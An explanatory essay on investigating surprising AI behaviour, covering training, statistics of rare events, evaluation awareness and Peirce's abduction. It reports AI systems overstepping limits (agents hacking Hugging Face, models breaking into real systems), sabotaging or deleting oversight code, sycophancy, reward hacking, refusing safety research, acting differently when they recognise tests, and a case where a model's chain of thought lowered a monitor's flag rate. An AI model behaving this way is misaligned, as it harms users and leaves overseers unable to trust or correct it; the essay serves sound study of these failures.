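# From surprising model behaviour to its cause: how to investigate anomalies in AI systems

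## What does it mean to explain a surprising result from an AI model?

Anomaly investigation in artificial intelligence means finding out why a model did something nobody expected. Some researchers call it model forensics. It draws on philosophers' long study of how people reason from a surprising fact to a hypothesis, and on engineers' procedures for finding the cause of a failure. Most of the models investigated are large language models, which are programs that produce text. When a developer connects one to tools, it can also run commands, edit files and send messages, and is then called an agent.

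Aditya and Gerson begin *Why did my model do that* with an imagined case in which a company discovers that its coding agent has put a bug into the code that monitors the agent. The agent may have been scheming (working covertly against its developer), misunderstood the task, or made an ordinary programming mistake. The faulty line of code could be the same in each case.

The right response to a surprising result depends on its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on model forensics, discusses a case in which a model deletes oversight code. If the model was confused, perhaps only trying to make a program respond faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it would find a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection. The deleted code fits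 both explanations, so the company has to find out which is true before it can know whether its fix will work.

### How a model acquires its behaviour

A language model is a neural network. In the Niskanen Center's *AI psychology with Jack Lindsey*, Lindsey, who leads the "Model Psych" team at the AI company Anthropic, describes such networks as many small, simple computing units loosely modelled on neurons. Numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between the units, and training means adjusting those weights.

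Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next word, or piece of a word, more accurately. In an example from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a network continues "to be or not to" with "the", and the training algorithm changes the weights to make "be" more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller set of examples of the answers it wants. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm strengthens the patterns that led to high scores.

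Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. An investigator can read it like any other text, but it may not accurately describe what caused the answer. Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes text. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and investigators need special tools to read them.

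The network is also only part of the product. A company may add a system prompt (standing instructions that the user often cannot see), filters or a search tool. Users of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 noticed that it refused to criticise China's ruling party, and by CSET's account the refusals disappeared when people ran the downloaded weights on their own. CSET attributes the refusals to a layer of software around the network, in which case searching the network's activations would not have revealed the cause.

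### Surprising compared with what?

An anomaly is a result that departs from a stated expectation about how a model behaves. In the opening case, if the engineers had expected the agent never to damage its monitoring code, a single bug there would be an anomaly. If they had expected a bug in about one of every fifty edits, whatever the file, only a cluster of bugs in the monitoring code would need explaining.

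Gerson and Aditya make a similar judgement in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, rating behaviour as surprising when well-known tendencies of models do not predict it. In one of their test settings, a model improving a funding email discovers that the company's product serves mass surveillance, and sometimes tells the investors. The disclosure is dramatic but not very surprising, since developers train models to be honest. In another setting, the task is to guess a secret number, and some models open the file that contains it. Gerson and Aditya find this harder to predict from any familiar tendency.

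The same result can be an anomaly on one theory and a prediction on another. Researchers have found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may express a desire to harm humans in conversations that have nothing to do with code. This is surprising if you expect narrow training to have narrow effects, but less so on the account in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). *The Persona Selection Model* argues that pretraining teaches a network to imitate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer, and people who slip vulnerabilities into code are more likely to be malicious. The account also explains why the broad effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

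Marks and colleagues set out this account after both findings were known, although the ideas behind it are older. A theory fitted to a result afterwards deserves less credit than one that predicted it. The same is true of an expectation reconstructed from memory, so it is best to write the expectation down before the test, including the model, the input, the behaviour and how often it is expected to occur. Without that record, investigators have no firm basis for moving from surprise to hypothesis, a step the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction.

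### Three questions in one "why"

Someone who asks "Why did the model do that?" may want to know which feature of the input triggered the behaviour, which internal computation produced it, or what in training gave rise to that computation. These questions can have very different answers.

Suppose an accounting firm uses a model to tidy its spreadsheets and finds that it sometimes rounds every figure to the nearest thousand, which nobody requested. The firm's engineers run one file many times, changing only its name. The model rounds the figures in 70 out of 100 runs when the name contains the word "budget", but in only 2 out of 100 when they replace that word with "data". The engineers have correctly identified a trigger for the rounding.

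They still do not know how the file name leads the network to round the figures. The word "budget" may trigger a general notion of documents for senior managers, who like round numbers. Or it may trigger one particular table that the network memorised in training, with all figures in thousands. Both explanations fit every run so far, but they lead to different predictions for new files. If the first is right, the figures in a file called "board summary" should also be rounded. If the second is right, rounding should occur only in files that resemble the memorised table.

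Suppose the engineers then study the activations and establish that the managerial account is right. They still would not know where the association came from. The network could have learned it in pretraining, from thousands of real reports to managers, or in reinforcement learning, if the people who scored its answers preferred neat tables. The developer would have to correct the data in the first case and the scoring in the second. Starting from the training records would also leave gaps, because proof that the scorers rewarded neat tables would show how a habit of rounding could arise, but not why "budget" triggers it and "payroll" does not.

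Which answer matters depends on who is asking. The firm can rename its files and carry on, but the developer needs to look at training to find out whether the next model will have the same fault.

The insecure-code result shows the same separation in a real case. Researchers knew the behaviour's origin from the start because they had chosen the training data, but finding the internal computation took separate work. As Marks and colleagues recount, a later study of OpenAI's GPT-4o found a pattern in the activations, a "toxic persona" feature, that researchers could turn up or down to strengthen or weaken the misbehaviour. Methods that suit one question may also be of little use for another. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour,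 and tools for reading activations did not improve the predictions.

### Why behaviour does not reveal its own cause

Even a transcript, the full record of a run's prompts, outputs and tool calls, is usually compatible with several causes of the model's behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes two cases in which a model has the task of repaying a friend whose account name is "jack.thompson". In the first, the prompt also gives the model a side task of sending money to "jack.thompsom", and the model does so. In the second, the researchers let a model carry out the honest repayment and then changed every "thompson" in the transcript to "thompsom". Both transcripts show a payment to the same wrong account, so an investigator cannot tell from the payment alone which model had a hidden purpose.

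Several explanations of a model's behaviour can remain possible even when we know how a developer trained it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent that earns reward by passing tests and pleasing an automatic scorer. One possible agent pursues reward for its own sake. Another has a long-term goal and collects reward only so that the developer will deploy it. A third has no overall goal, only a set of narrow habits that happen to suit the tasks. Reinforcement learning acts on the behaviour it scores, and all three agents could earn the maximum reward, so reward alone might not favour any of them. The essay names other influences that might favour one kind of agent, such as a tendency of the training process to produce simpler or faster computations, but these only make some explanations more likely and do not establish which is true of a particular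 agent.

The true cause may also be missing from the investigator's list of hypotheses. Testers at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 search results that contained invented defamatory material about the company, and the model fabricated search results of its own. This looked like deception, but on closer examination Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection (text that an attacker plants to hijack a model) and that it had been trained to ignore such text. Investigators could not have reached this explanation by ruling out rival hypotheses unless somebody had thought of it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. The essay collects them to show that such explanations are common, so they are weak evidence of how often alarming behaviour is innocent.

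One kind of bad behaviour does not reliably indicate others. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* used reinforcement learning to produce models that cheated on their tasks. The cheating carried over in part to new tasks, but the models showed essentially no other misalignment, in sharp contrast to the insecure-code result. A single bad act is therefore not enough to infer a model's general character.

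*Model Incrimination*, a paper on methods for investigating surprising model behaviour, acknowledges that nobody has access to the ground truth about why a model acted, so it relies on agreement between independent experiments. Such agreement is good evidence only if the experiments would not all go wrong in the same way.

### Misalignment, mistakes and the meaning of "know"

For safety purposes, investigators most want to know whether a bad action was misalignment or a mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake as a system not knowing that its outputs will lead to harm the developer did not intend. The paper's example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that withstand human checking, although the system knows they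 are wrong. Its example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Later work on model forensics applies the same test to users' intentions.

Mistakes and misalignment call for different defences. Shah and colleagues recommend reducing mistakes by making the system more capable, checking automatically that its actions are safe, releasing it gradually and keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes. They recommend training under better oversight to prevent misalignment and, in case that fails, treating the system as an untrusted insider by restricting its access and monitoring its actions.

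The definition depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. They include a learned, "instinctive" bias, as well as a model that has learned in training to honestly believe that some harmful action is good. Misalignment in their sense therefore does not require a secret plan or concealment. Two investigators could agree on every fact of a case and still classify it differently if one of them uses "know" in its everyday sense.

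This question came up outside the laboratory in 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. External researchers went to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour and reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The first question in *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a proposal for further tests, is whether the model knew that OpenAI did not want the attack.

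### Do models have motives?

Words such as "know" and "intend" come from human psychology, and it is not obvious that they apply to a neural network. One response is to use such words in a weaker sense. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" to mean a summary of an AI's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions. Nothing inside the network has to resemble a motive, so a tendency to close every open bracket in a piece of code would qualify. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* likewise treats motives as simple factors that help explain behaviour across many contexts. It compares this to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier defined a model's beliefs and intentions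 as consistent patterns of behaviour, for much the same reason.

A claim about a model's motives can be tested if it is read as a prediction about behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI compared how far a model's behaviour followed the preferences of the grader that scores it and those of other authorities. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences, while the differences in how far it followed the other authorities changed comparatively little. One can use that result to predict behaviour without deciding whether the model cares about the grader in any richer sense.

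*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports Lindsey's worry that there may be no single coherent motive to find. A "split-brained" model might hold a belief at one word of a text and not at another, or one of its circuits might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. Marks and colleagues give an example that looks rather like this. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its chain of thought, opened its answer by denying it, and then corrected itself, so it is hard to say what the model believed about the sum halfway through. Their best guess is that the model combined a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions with a picture of the Assistant as knowledgeable.

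Lindsey also asks whose motive an investigator would be describing. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but find it more doubtful to attribute them to the network that writes the character. They compare an odd error by a model to a character's remark that water boils at 50°C. A reader can't tell from the remark alone whether the author wanted the character to be wrong, didn't know better, or was using the number to send readers a coded message. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has aims of its own.

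The modest reading of "motive" still holds against much of this, since a factor can predict behaviour even if there is no unified agent behind it. But the factor has to keep predicting behaviour when the setting changes. A reader commenting on *Why did my model do that* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the model Kimi K2 Thinking defends a shortcut as acceptable just after taking it, but judges the identical shortcut unacceptable in a different context. "It thought the shortcut was legitimate" then describes one context and isn't a general explanation. *Stated values, revealed habits* recommends speaking of a model's habits instead of its preferences or values. Calling something a habit is a weaker claim, but it gives no obvious way to distinguish misalignment from mistake, because a model can have a habit whether or not it knows that anyone objects to it.

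Investigators who want to keep the distinction can define "knew" in terms of behaviour too. If the agent in the opening case introduces bugs into its monitoring code mainly when it has reason to think nobody will review the change, its behaviour depends on what its developer would object to, which ordinary clumsiness would not predict. If its bugs are spread evenly across every file it edits, reviewed or not, the investigator has no such reason to say it knew.

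## How can one tell that the surprise is real?

A surprising result may be a fluke, or the product of a bad scoring program or broken test software, and have nothing to do with the model or its motives. Ruling out these causes usually takes much less work than studying the model, so it makes sense to do it first.

### Rerun, read and compare

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different behaviour on different runs. Investigators therefore begin by running the case again with the same model version, instructions and settings. If the behaviour returns in most runs, it was not a fluke, but if it doesn't return, it may just be rare.

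Investigators need to read the raw transcripts, because a score leaves out most of what happened. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends reading many of them by hand. In one of its cases, Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only a specified tool and disobeyed. A score would record only the violation, while the transcript would also show that the tool was corrupted.

The score often comes from another language model acting as a grader. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag about two in every 200 runs of a harmless model, so three flags would mean very little. People can check a grader by labelling a sample of answers themselves, including some that it passed.

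Anthropic relied heavily on such graders in its 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It trusts differences between conditions more than absolute rates, since a grader that is too strict should be too strict in both conditions. That reasoning fails if the grader reacts to something else that differs between them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, but about 50% when the chain of thought was removed. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which made the monitor less likely to flag its actions.

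Faults in test software are common enough that even published results need correcting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, carried wrong scores on a health benchmark for almost three weeks because of a misconfigured evaluation. But a fault does not always fully explain the behaviour. In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompts told the models that they had no internet access, while a configuration error had left the connection open. The error explained how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them. Anthropic at first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

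Comparing a result with a control setting and with other models shows whether it is unusual. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 would help with AI safety research, and Anthropic published the findings in that model's system card. The model refused in 26% of interactions. It refused less often when the same tasks came with a general research objective, so the safety purpose seemed to make refusal more likely. The earlier models Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had refused in 62% and 60% of interactions, so the behaviour was not new and had become less common.

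A result of zero needs a control too. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face hack, but this could have meant that the simulation was too hard or too confusing. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38% of runs, so the simulation could produce the behaviour.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

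Suppose a model gives three odd outputs in 200 runs. The observed rate is 1.5%, but the true rate could be quite different. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest method adds and subtracts the same margin on either side of the observed rate, which in this case gives an impossible lower limit below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

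(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a behaviour appears in 3 of 200 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 0.5% to 4.3%, so it might occur as rarely as once in 200 runs or as often as once in 23.

Failing to reproduce a rare behaviour is often weak evidence that the behaviour isn't real. If its true rate is 1.5%, 20 reruns have a 74% chance of not producing it. If the rate is 0.5%, investigators need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Comparisons based on so few occurrences are just as weak. Suppose 200 runs gave three odd outputs and 200 runs of a control setting gave none. If the settings made no difference, all three would still come from the same setting about a quarter of the time.

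The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 200 runs consist of ten runs on each of 20 prompts, and all three odd outputs came from one prompt, the investigators have learned that one prompt in 20 produces odd outputs. Anthropic similarly notes that when a model is sampled repeatedly from the same moments in a transcript, the samples are so highly correlated that more of them add little precision.

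Many anomalies turn up because somebody went looking for them. A developer might compare a new model with the old one on 1,000 unrelated measures and investigate any difference so large that chance would produce it only 5% of the time. The developer should expect about 50 false alarms if nothing has changed. If ten measures really have changed and the developer catches them all, about five in six alarms will be false. Dividing the 5% threshold by 1,000 (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% at most, but small real changes will then go unnoticed. The developer could instead repeat only the flagged measures on fresh runs, where two or three of the 50 false alarms should cross the 5% threshold again.

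Researchers also need fresh runs to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a model has 100 quirks, each with a true rate of 2%, and researchers count each one in a separate set of 200 runs. On average, each quirk will occur four times, but the most frequent one will probably occur nine or ten times. If they pick that one because it is striking, they will report a rate of nearly 5%, and a new set of runs will probably give a rate closer to 2%. They should therefore leave out the runs in which they noticed the behaviour when they estimate its rate. They should also decide in advance how many new runs to do, because stopping as soon as the behaviour reappears inflates the rate again.

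### Three faults that looked like one

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. By late August they were so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened an investigation, which found three separate bugs in the software that runs its models for users.

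The earliest was a routing error. Anthropic had set up servers for a new version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in much longer texts, and from 5 August some ordinary requests went to those servers by mistake. Only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% were affected. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

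On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The remaining bug affected how a language model chooses its next token. The model calculates a probability for each possible token and then chooses among the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They later found that parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and could rank different tokens as most likely. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary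 by then. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug that affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. With some configurations, this method returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on.

Because the bugs overlapped, users reported different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Together, the complaints looked like random deterioration and did not point to any single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change in server load, which was routine maintenance. The company's evaluations did not show the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users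 had not reported, which made it harder to find examples to reproduce.

The engineers used specific examples from users and patterns across different uses to separate the problems. They reversed the TPU configuration change on 2 September and began correcting the routing on 4 September. They reproduced the compiler bug with a small program that gave correct results on ordinary processors. They first saw that bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the related change there, then did the same for Opus 3 after noticing that users' complaints about it fitted the same bug. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

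None of these problems came from what the models had learned. The TPU and compiler bugs did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms, and Anthropic fixed the problems without retraining anything. An investigator who had only a transcript with Thai characters could easily suspect the training data. That suspicion would have been closer to the truth for early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or Arabic. Anthropic found evidence in the activations that the model had predicted the user's native language. The symptoms are similar in both cases, so an investigator could tell the causes apart only by comparing servers or looking inside the model.

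*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another apparent general decline, in spring 2026, to three changes in Anthropic's products. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and told the model to keep its messages short. At first, neither the company's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems, and two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from its staff. Engineers found that the instruction about length had caused a 3% drop on one evaluation only after they removed lines of the system prompt one by one and used a broader set of tests. Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations after the 2025 episode, but users still noticed the decline before its tests detected it.

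### When good scores hide a real change

OpenAI made the opposite error in April 2025, when it trusted its test results over people who sensed that something was wrong with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update did well on most of the company's evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

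Nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. Some testers were more worried about tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process had no evaluation for it. The company released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

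OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test also drew on those ratings, so it was poor evidence that the change was harmless. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, a model trained on their ratings will do well in such a test even if it has become more sycophantic.

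A good score is evidence against a suspected problem only if the test would have detected it. The testers' unease was vague, but no launch evaluation measured what worried them. OpenAI could have measured it by giving both versions of the model a hundred messages in which the user was plainly wrong, then having people count how often each version agreed with the user, without knowing which version they were reading. The company has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative warnings even when A/B results look good.

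### When the model recognises the test

A behaviour can appear reliably in a test but not in ordinary use, or the reverse. One possible reason is evaluation awareness, which UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes as models recognising that they are being evaluated and changing their behaviour as a result. Many researchers use the term for the recognition alone, and it is useful to distinguish the recognition from the change in behaviour.

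Models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from evaluations and real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores were between 0.76 and 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models were asked directly, so these scores don't measure how often they consider the question unprompted. The ratings also depended partly on features unrelated to testing. Which model had written a real-use transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and every model that judged them rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use.

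A model that recognises a test may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing is at stake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* mentions Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular bad action and deliberately took that action. When Anthropic recreated one of its security incidents in simulation, its newer models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had said that the environment was fake. The environment was indeed fake, so it is hard to predict what the models would do in a real one.

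Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) contrasts two experiments that added or removed remarks about being tested in a model's chain of thought. Schoen and colleagues found that this changed how often models took covert actions, whereas Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. The experiments measured different behaviour, so both findings may be correct. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. Investigators therefore can't dismiss a result merely because the model mentioned a test, and have to find out whether recognising the test changed its behaviour in that case.

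Investigators also cannot assume that a model has failed to recognise a test just because it never mentions one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations using the activations of each of six openly available models. Yet at least 93.9% of every model's responses to a set of honesty questions contained no sign that it was aware of being tested. The activations may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and real chats, so they do not prove that the models had silently concluded they were in a test, but they do make a model's silence weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

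Models' ability to recognise tests has already limited what outside testers can conclude. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. In January 2026, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic agreed on a summary in which the testing counted as evidence neither for nor against the model's alignment.

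More realistic tests help, but only partly. UK AISI simulated a coding agent working inside an AI company, using tasks based on its own staff's real use. Models could not reliably distinguish these runs from the originals, so the simulated setting no longer revealed the test. But when asked, they could still distinguish UK AISI's alignment tests from ordinary work, because the tasks themselves looked suspicious. A safety test has to offer some opportunity to misbehave, and models may be recognising that opportunity.

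### Saving the evidence

Most of these checks require investigators to rerun the incident, so somebody has to save the necessary records before anything changes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats the full message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum. An agent edits files as it works, so restarting it from the final files gives it a different task from the original.

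A replay also depends on the responses of outside tools, such as websites or databases, which may have changed since the original run. If nobody saved the original responses, investigators can have another language model simulate them, as Anthropic did in its investigation of the security incidents. Anthropic warns that imperfect simulations may lead to unrepresentative behaviour. It also restarted the models partway through their transcripts, and a model restarted after it has begun to do harm may continue partly because of what the transcript already contains.

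Anthropic's product faults suggest also recording the exact model version, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the server that handled the request. Investigators also need the exact input the model received on every turn. In the 2026 deletion bug, the software stopped sending the model its own earlier reasoning, so a copy of what the user saw would not have been enough to reproduce the problem.

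Investigators also need to know which records exist. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff later came across these while collecting material for METR and found a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Records of ordinary use are harder to search because they contain users' private conversations. After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would build tools for investigating users' complaints without weakening their privacy.

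## What do abduction and retroduction allow an investigator to conclude?

Once investigators have used reruns and controls to confirm that an anomaly is real, they need a hypothesis about its cause. Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American scientist and philosopher, thought that forming a hypothesis was a kind of reasoning with its own logic, which he worked on throughout his career. In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), he argued that this reasoning begins with a broken expectation. We learn nothing new from an event that we expected, he said, but when an event surprises us, we want an idea that connects it with what we already knew. Peirce called the reasoning that leads to such an idea abduction or retroduction. The critical realists, a later school of philosophers, use "retroduction" in a different sense.

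### Peirce's schema

Peirce gave abduction a logical form in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, part of his Harvard lectures of 1903:

1. Somebody observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

*Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans*, a book chapter on this tradition, discusses an example from Peirce's travels. After landing at a seaport in a Turkish province, Peirce met a man on horseback with four horsemen holding a canopy over his head. He could think of no one but the governor who would receive such an honour, so he inferred that this was the governor. The guess was sensible, but it depended on whom Peirce could think of, and a visiting prince might have had a canopy too.

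Peirce meant abduction to reach a very weak conclusion. If A would produce C, and C has happened, an investigator can conclude only that there is reason to suspect that A is true. Concluding that A is true would be a fallacy, because something else may have produced C. In *On the Justification of Abduction*, part of a 1902 grant application, Peirce wrote that abduction "only concludes interrogatively". In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he added that it "commits us to nothing" and only puts a hypothesis on the list of cases to be tried.

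Investigators can therefore apply the schema several times to one anomaly and reach incompatible suspicions. The bug in the monitoring code would be unsurprising if the coding agent were scheming, and equally unsurprising if it had misunderstood its task. An incident report that shows only how scheming would explain the bug gives investigators a reason to test for scheming, but not to conclude that it occurred.

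### Where the hypothesis comes from

Peirce also claimed that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces new ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that the schema cannot do this. The hypothesis A already appears in the second line, so somebody must have thought of it before drawing the conclusion. Peirce had made much the same point in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, where he noted immediately after setting out the schema that nobody can conjecture A until its entire content is present in the premise.

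One reply is that the reasoner thinks of A in the premise and in the conclusion at the same moment, so the premise comes first only in logical order. Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, finds this incomplete, because A could still have come from somewhere other than abduction. Mohammadian considers a different objection more powerful, which is that the schema describes how A relates to C but not how anyone came up with A.

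Peirce's own explanation was that people are surprisingly good at guessing. A physicist who meets a new phenomenon could suspect any of trillions of causes, including the positions of the planets or a mystical word spoken by the empress of China. Yet Peirce thought the physicist would get close to the right hypothesis within a dozen guesses. As Mohammadian describes, he attributed this to an instinct that evolved because our ancestors could not have survived by testing every possible idea about hunting or food. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), Peirce found good evidence for the instinct in only two subjects, the action of mechanical forces and how people and some animals think and feel. He did not expect it to work well on atoms, since our ancestors' survival never depended on guessing correctly about them.

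If Peirce was right, investigators of AI models should be wary of their first guesses, which often come from human psychology. For example, a model that skips part of a task strikes people as lazy. Such guesses may work fairly well if, as Marks and colleagues argue, a model plays a humanlike character. Investigators have much less reason to trust them about the computation inside the network, which is as far from everyday experience as atoms were.

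### Thinking of it, testing it, accepting it

Investigators have to think of a hypothesis, decide whether it is worth testing, and eventually accept or reject it. Different scholars have interpreted Peirce's abduction as each of these tasks. Mohammadian argues that it covers thinking of hypotheses and ranking them for testing, but not accepting them. On this reading, instinct produces a few plausible hypotheses, and the investigator then uses deliberate rules to rank them.

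Frankfurt considered treating abduction as a filter that lets through only the hypotheses worth testing. He rejected the idea because infinitely many hypotheses might account for any given fact, so the filter would stop very few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that perhaps a hypothesis makes a fact "a matter of course" only if it explains the fact satisfactorily, and that there may be only a handful of such hypotheses.

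These tasks call for different standards. When investigators list hypotheses, an improbable idea is welcome if it adds a possibility they had missed. When they choose what to test, they need to know how much effort a test would take and what it could rule out. They should accept a hypothesis only after it has passed tests that its rivals failed. If a team applies that last standard when listing hypotheses, it may never test an idea as unexpected as the one that explained Claude Opus 4.5's fabricated search results, which was that the model had mistaken the material for an attack. But a team that accepts a hypothesis before it has passed such tests will publish a promising idea as a finding.

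Peirce thought a hypothesis should be accepted through deduction, which means working out what else would be true if the hypothesis were, and induction, which means checking those consequences. *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans* repeats other scholars' version of the Turkish example, in which governors of the province speak French, so the traveller could test the hypothesis by addressing the man in French and seeing whether he answers. Peirce advised scientists to think of the most surprising consequence of their hypothesis and test it the next morning. He admired Dmitri Mendeleev, who put his rough arrangement of the chemical elements at risk by describing gallium, scandium and germanium in detail before anyone had discovered them.

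### Cheap tests first

Testing takes money, time, thought and energy, and Peirce thought that the order of tests should depend above all on saving these, which he called economy. *Lowell Lecture VIII* recommends trying a hypothesis that takes two or three days to test before one that takes a month, even if the quick one seems a good deal less likely. In *The Uncertainty of Scientific Results* Peirce called likelihood a "trifling merit" compared with being easy to refute, because a likely hypothesis is one that suits our preconceptions, which may be wrong.

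Some arithmetic supports the advice about quick tests. Suppose that a hypothesis with a 20% chance of being true takes three days to test, and a rival with a 60% chance takes 30 days. They cannot both be true, and each test gives a definite answer. Investigators who start with the quick test spend three days and then, in 80% of cases, another 30, which makes 27 days on average. If they start with the slow test, they spend 30 days and then, in 40% of cases, another three, or about 31 days on average. In general, if p is a hypothesis's probability and c the cost of testing it, A should come before B when:

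p(A)/c(A) > p(B)/c(B)

An investigator can run one test before another that needs ten times the resources, even if the first test's hypothesis is almost ten times less likely. Peirce would have distrusted such estimates, since he thought most judgements of likelihood were merely subjective. He made an exception for extreme cases, such as a man's claim that he could turn lead into gold, which Peirce would not have spent time testing.

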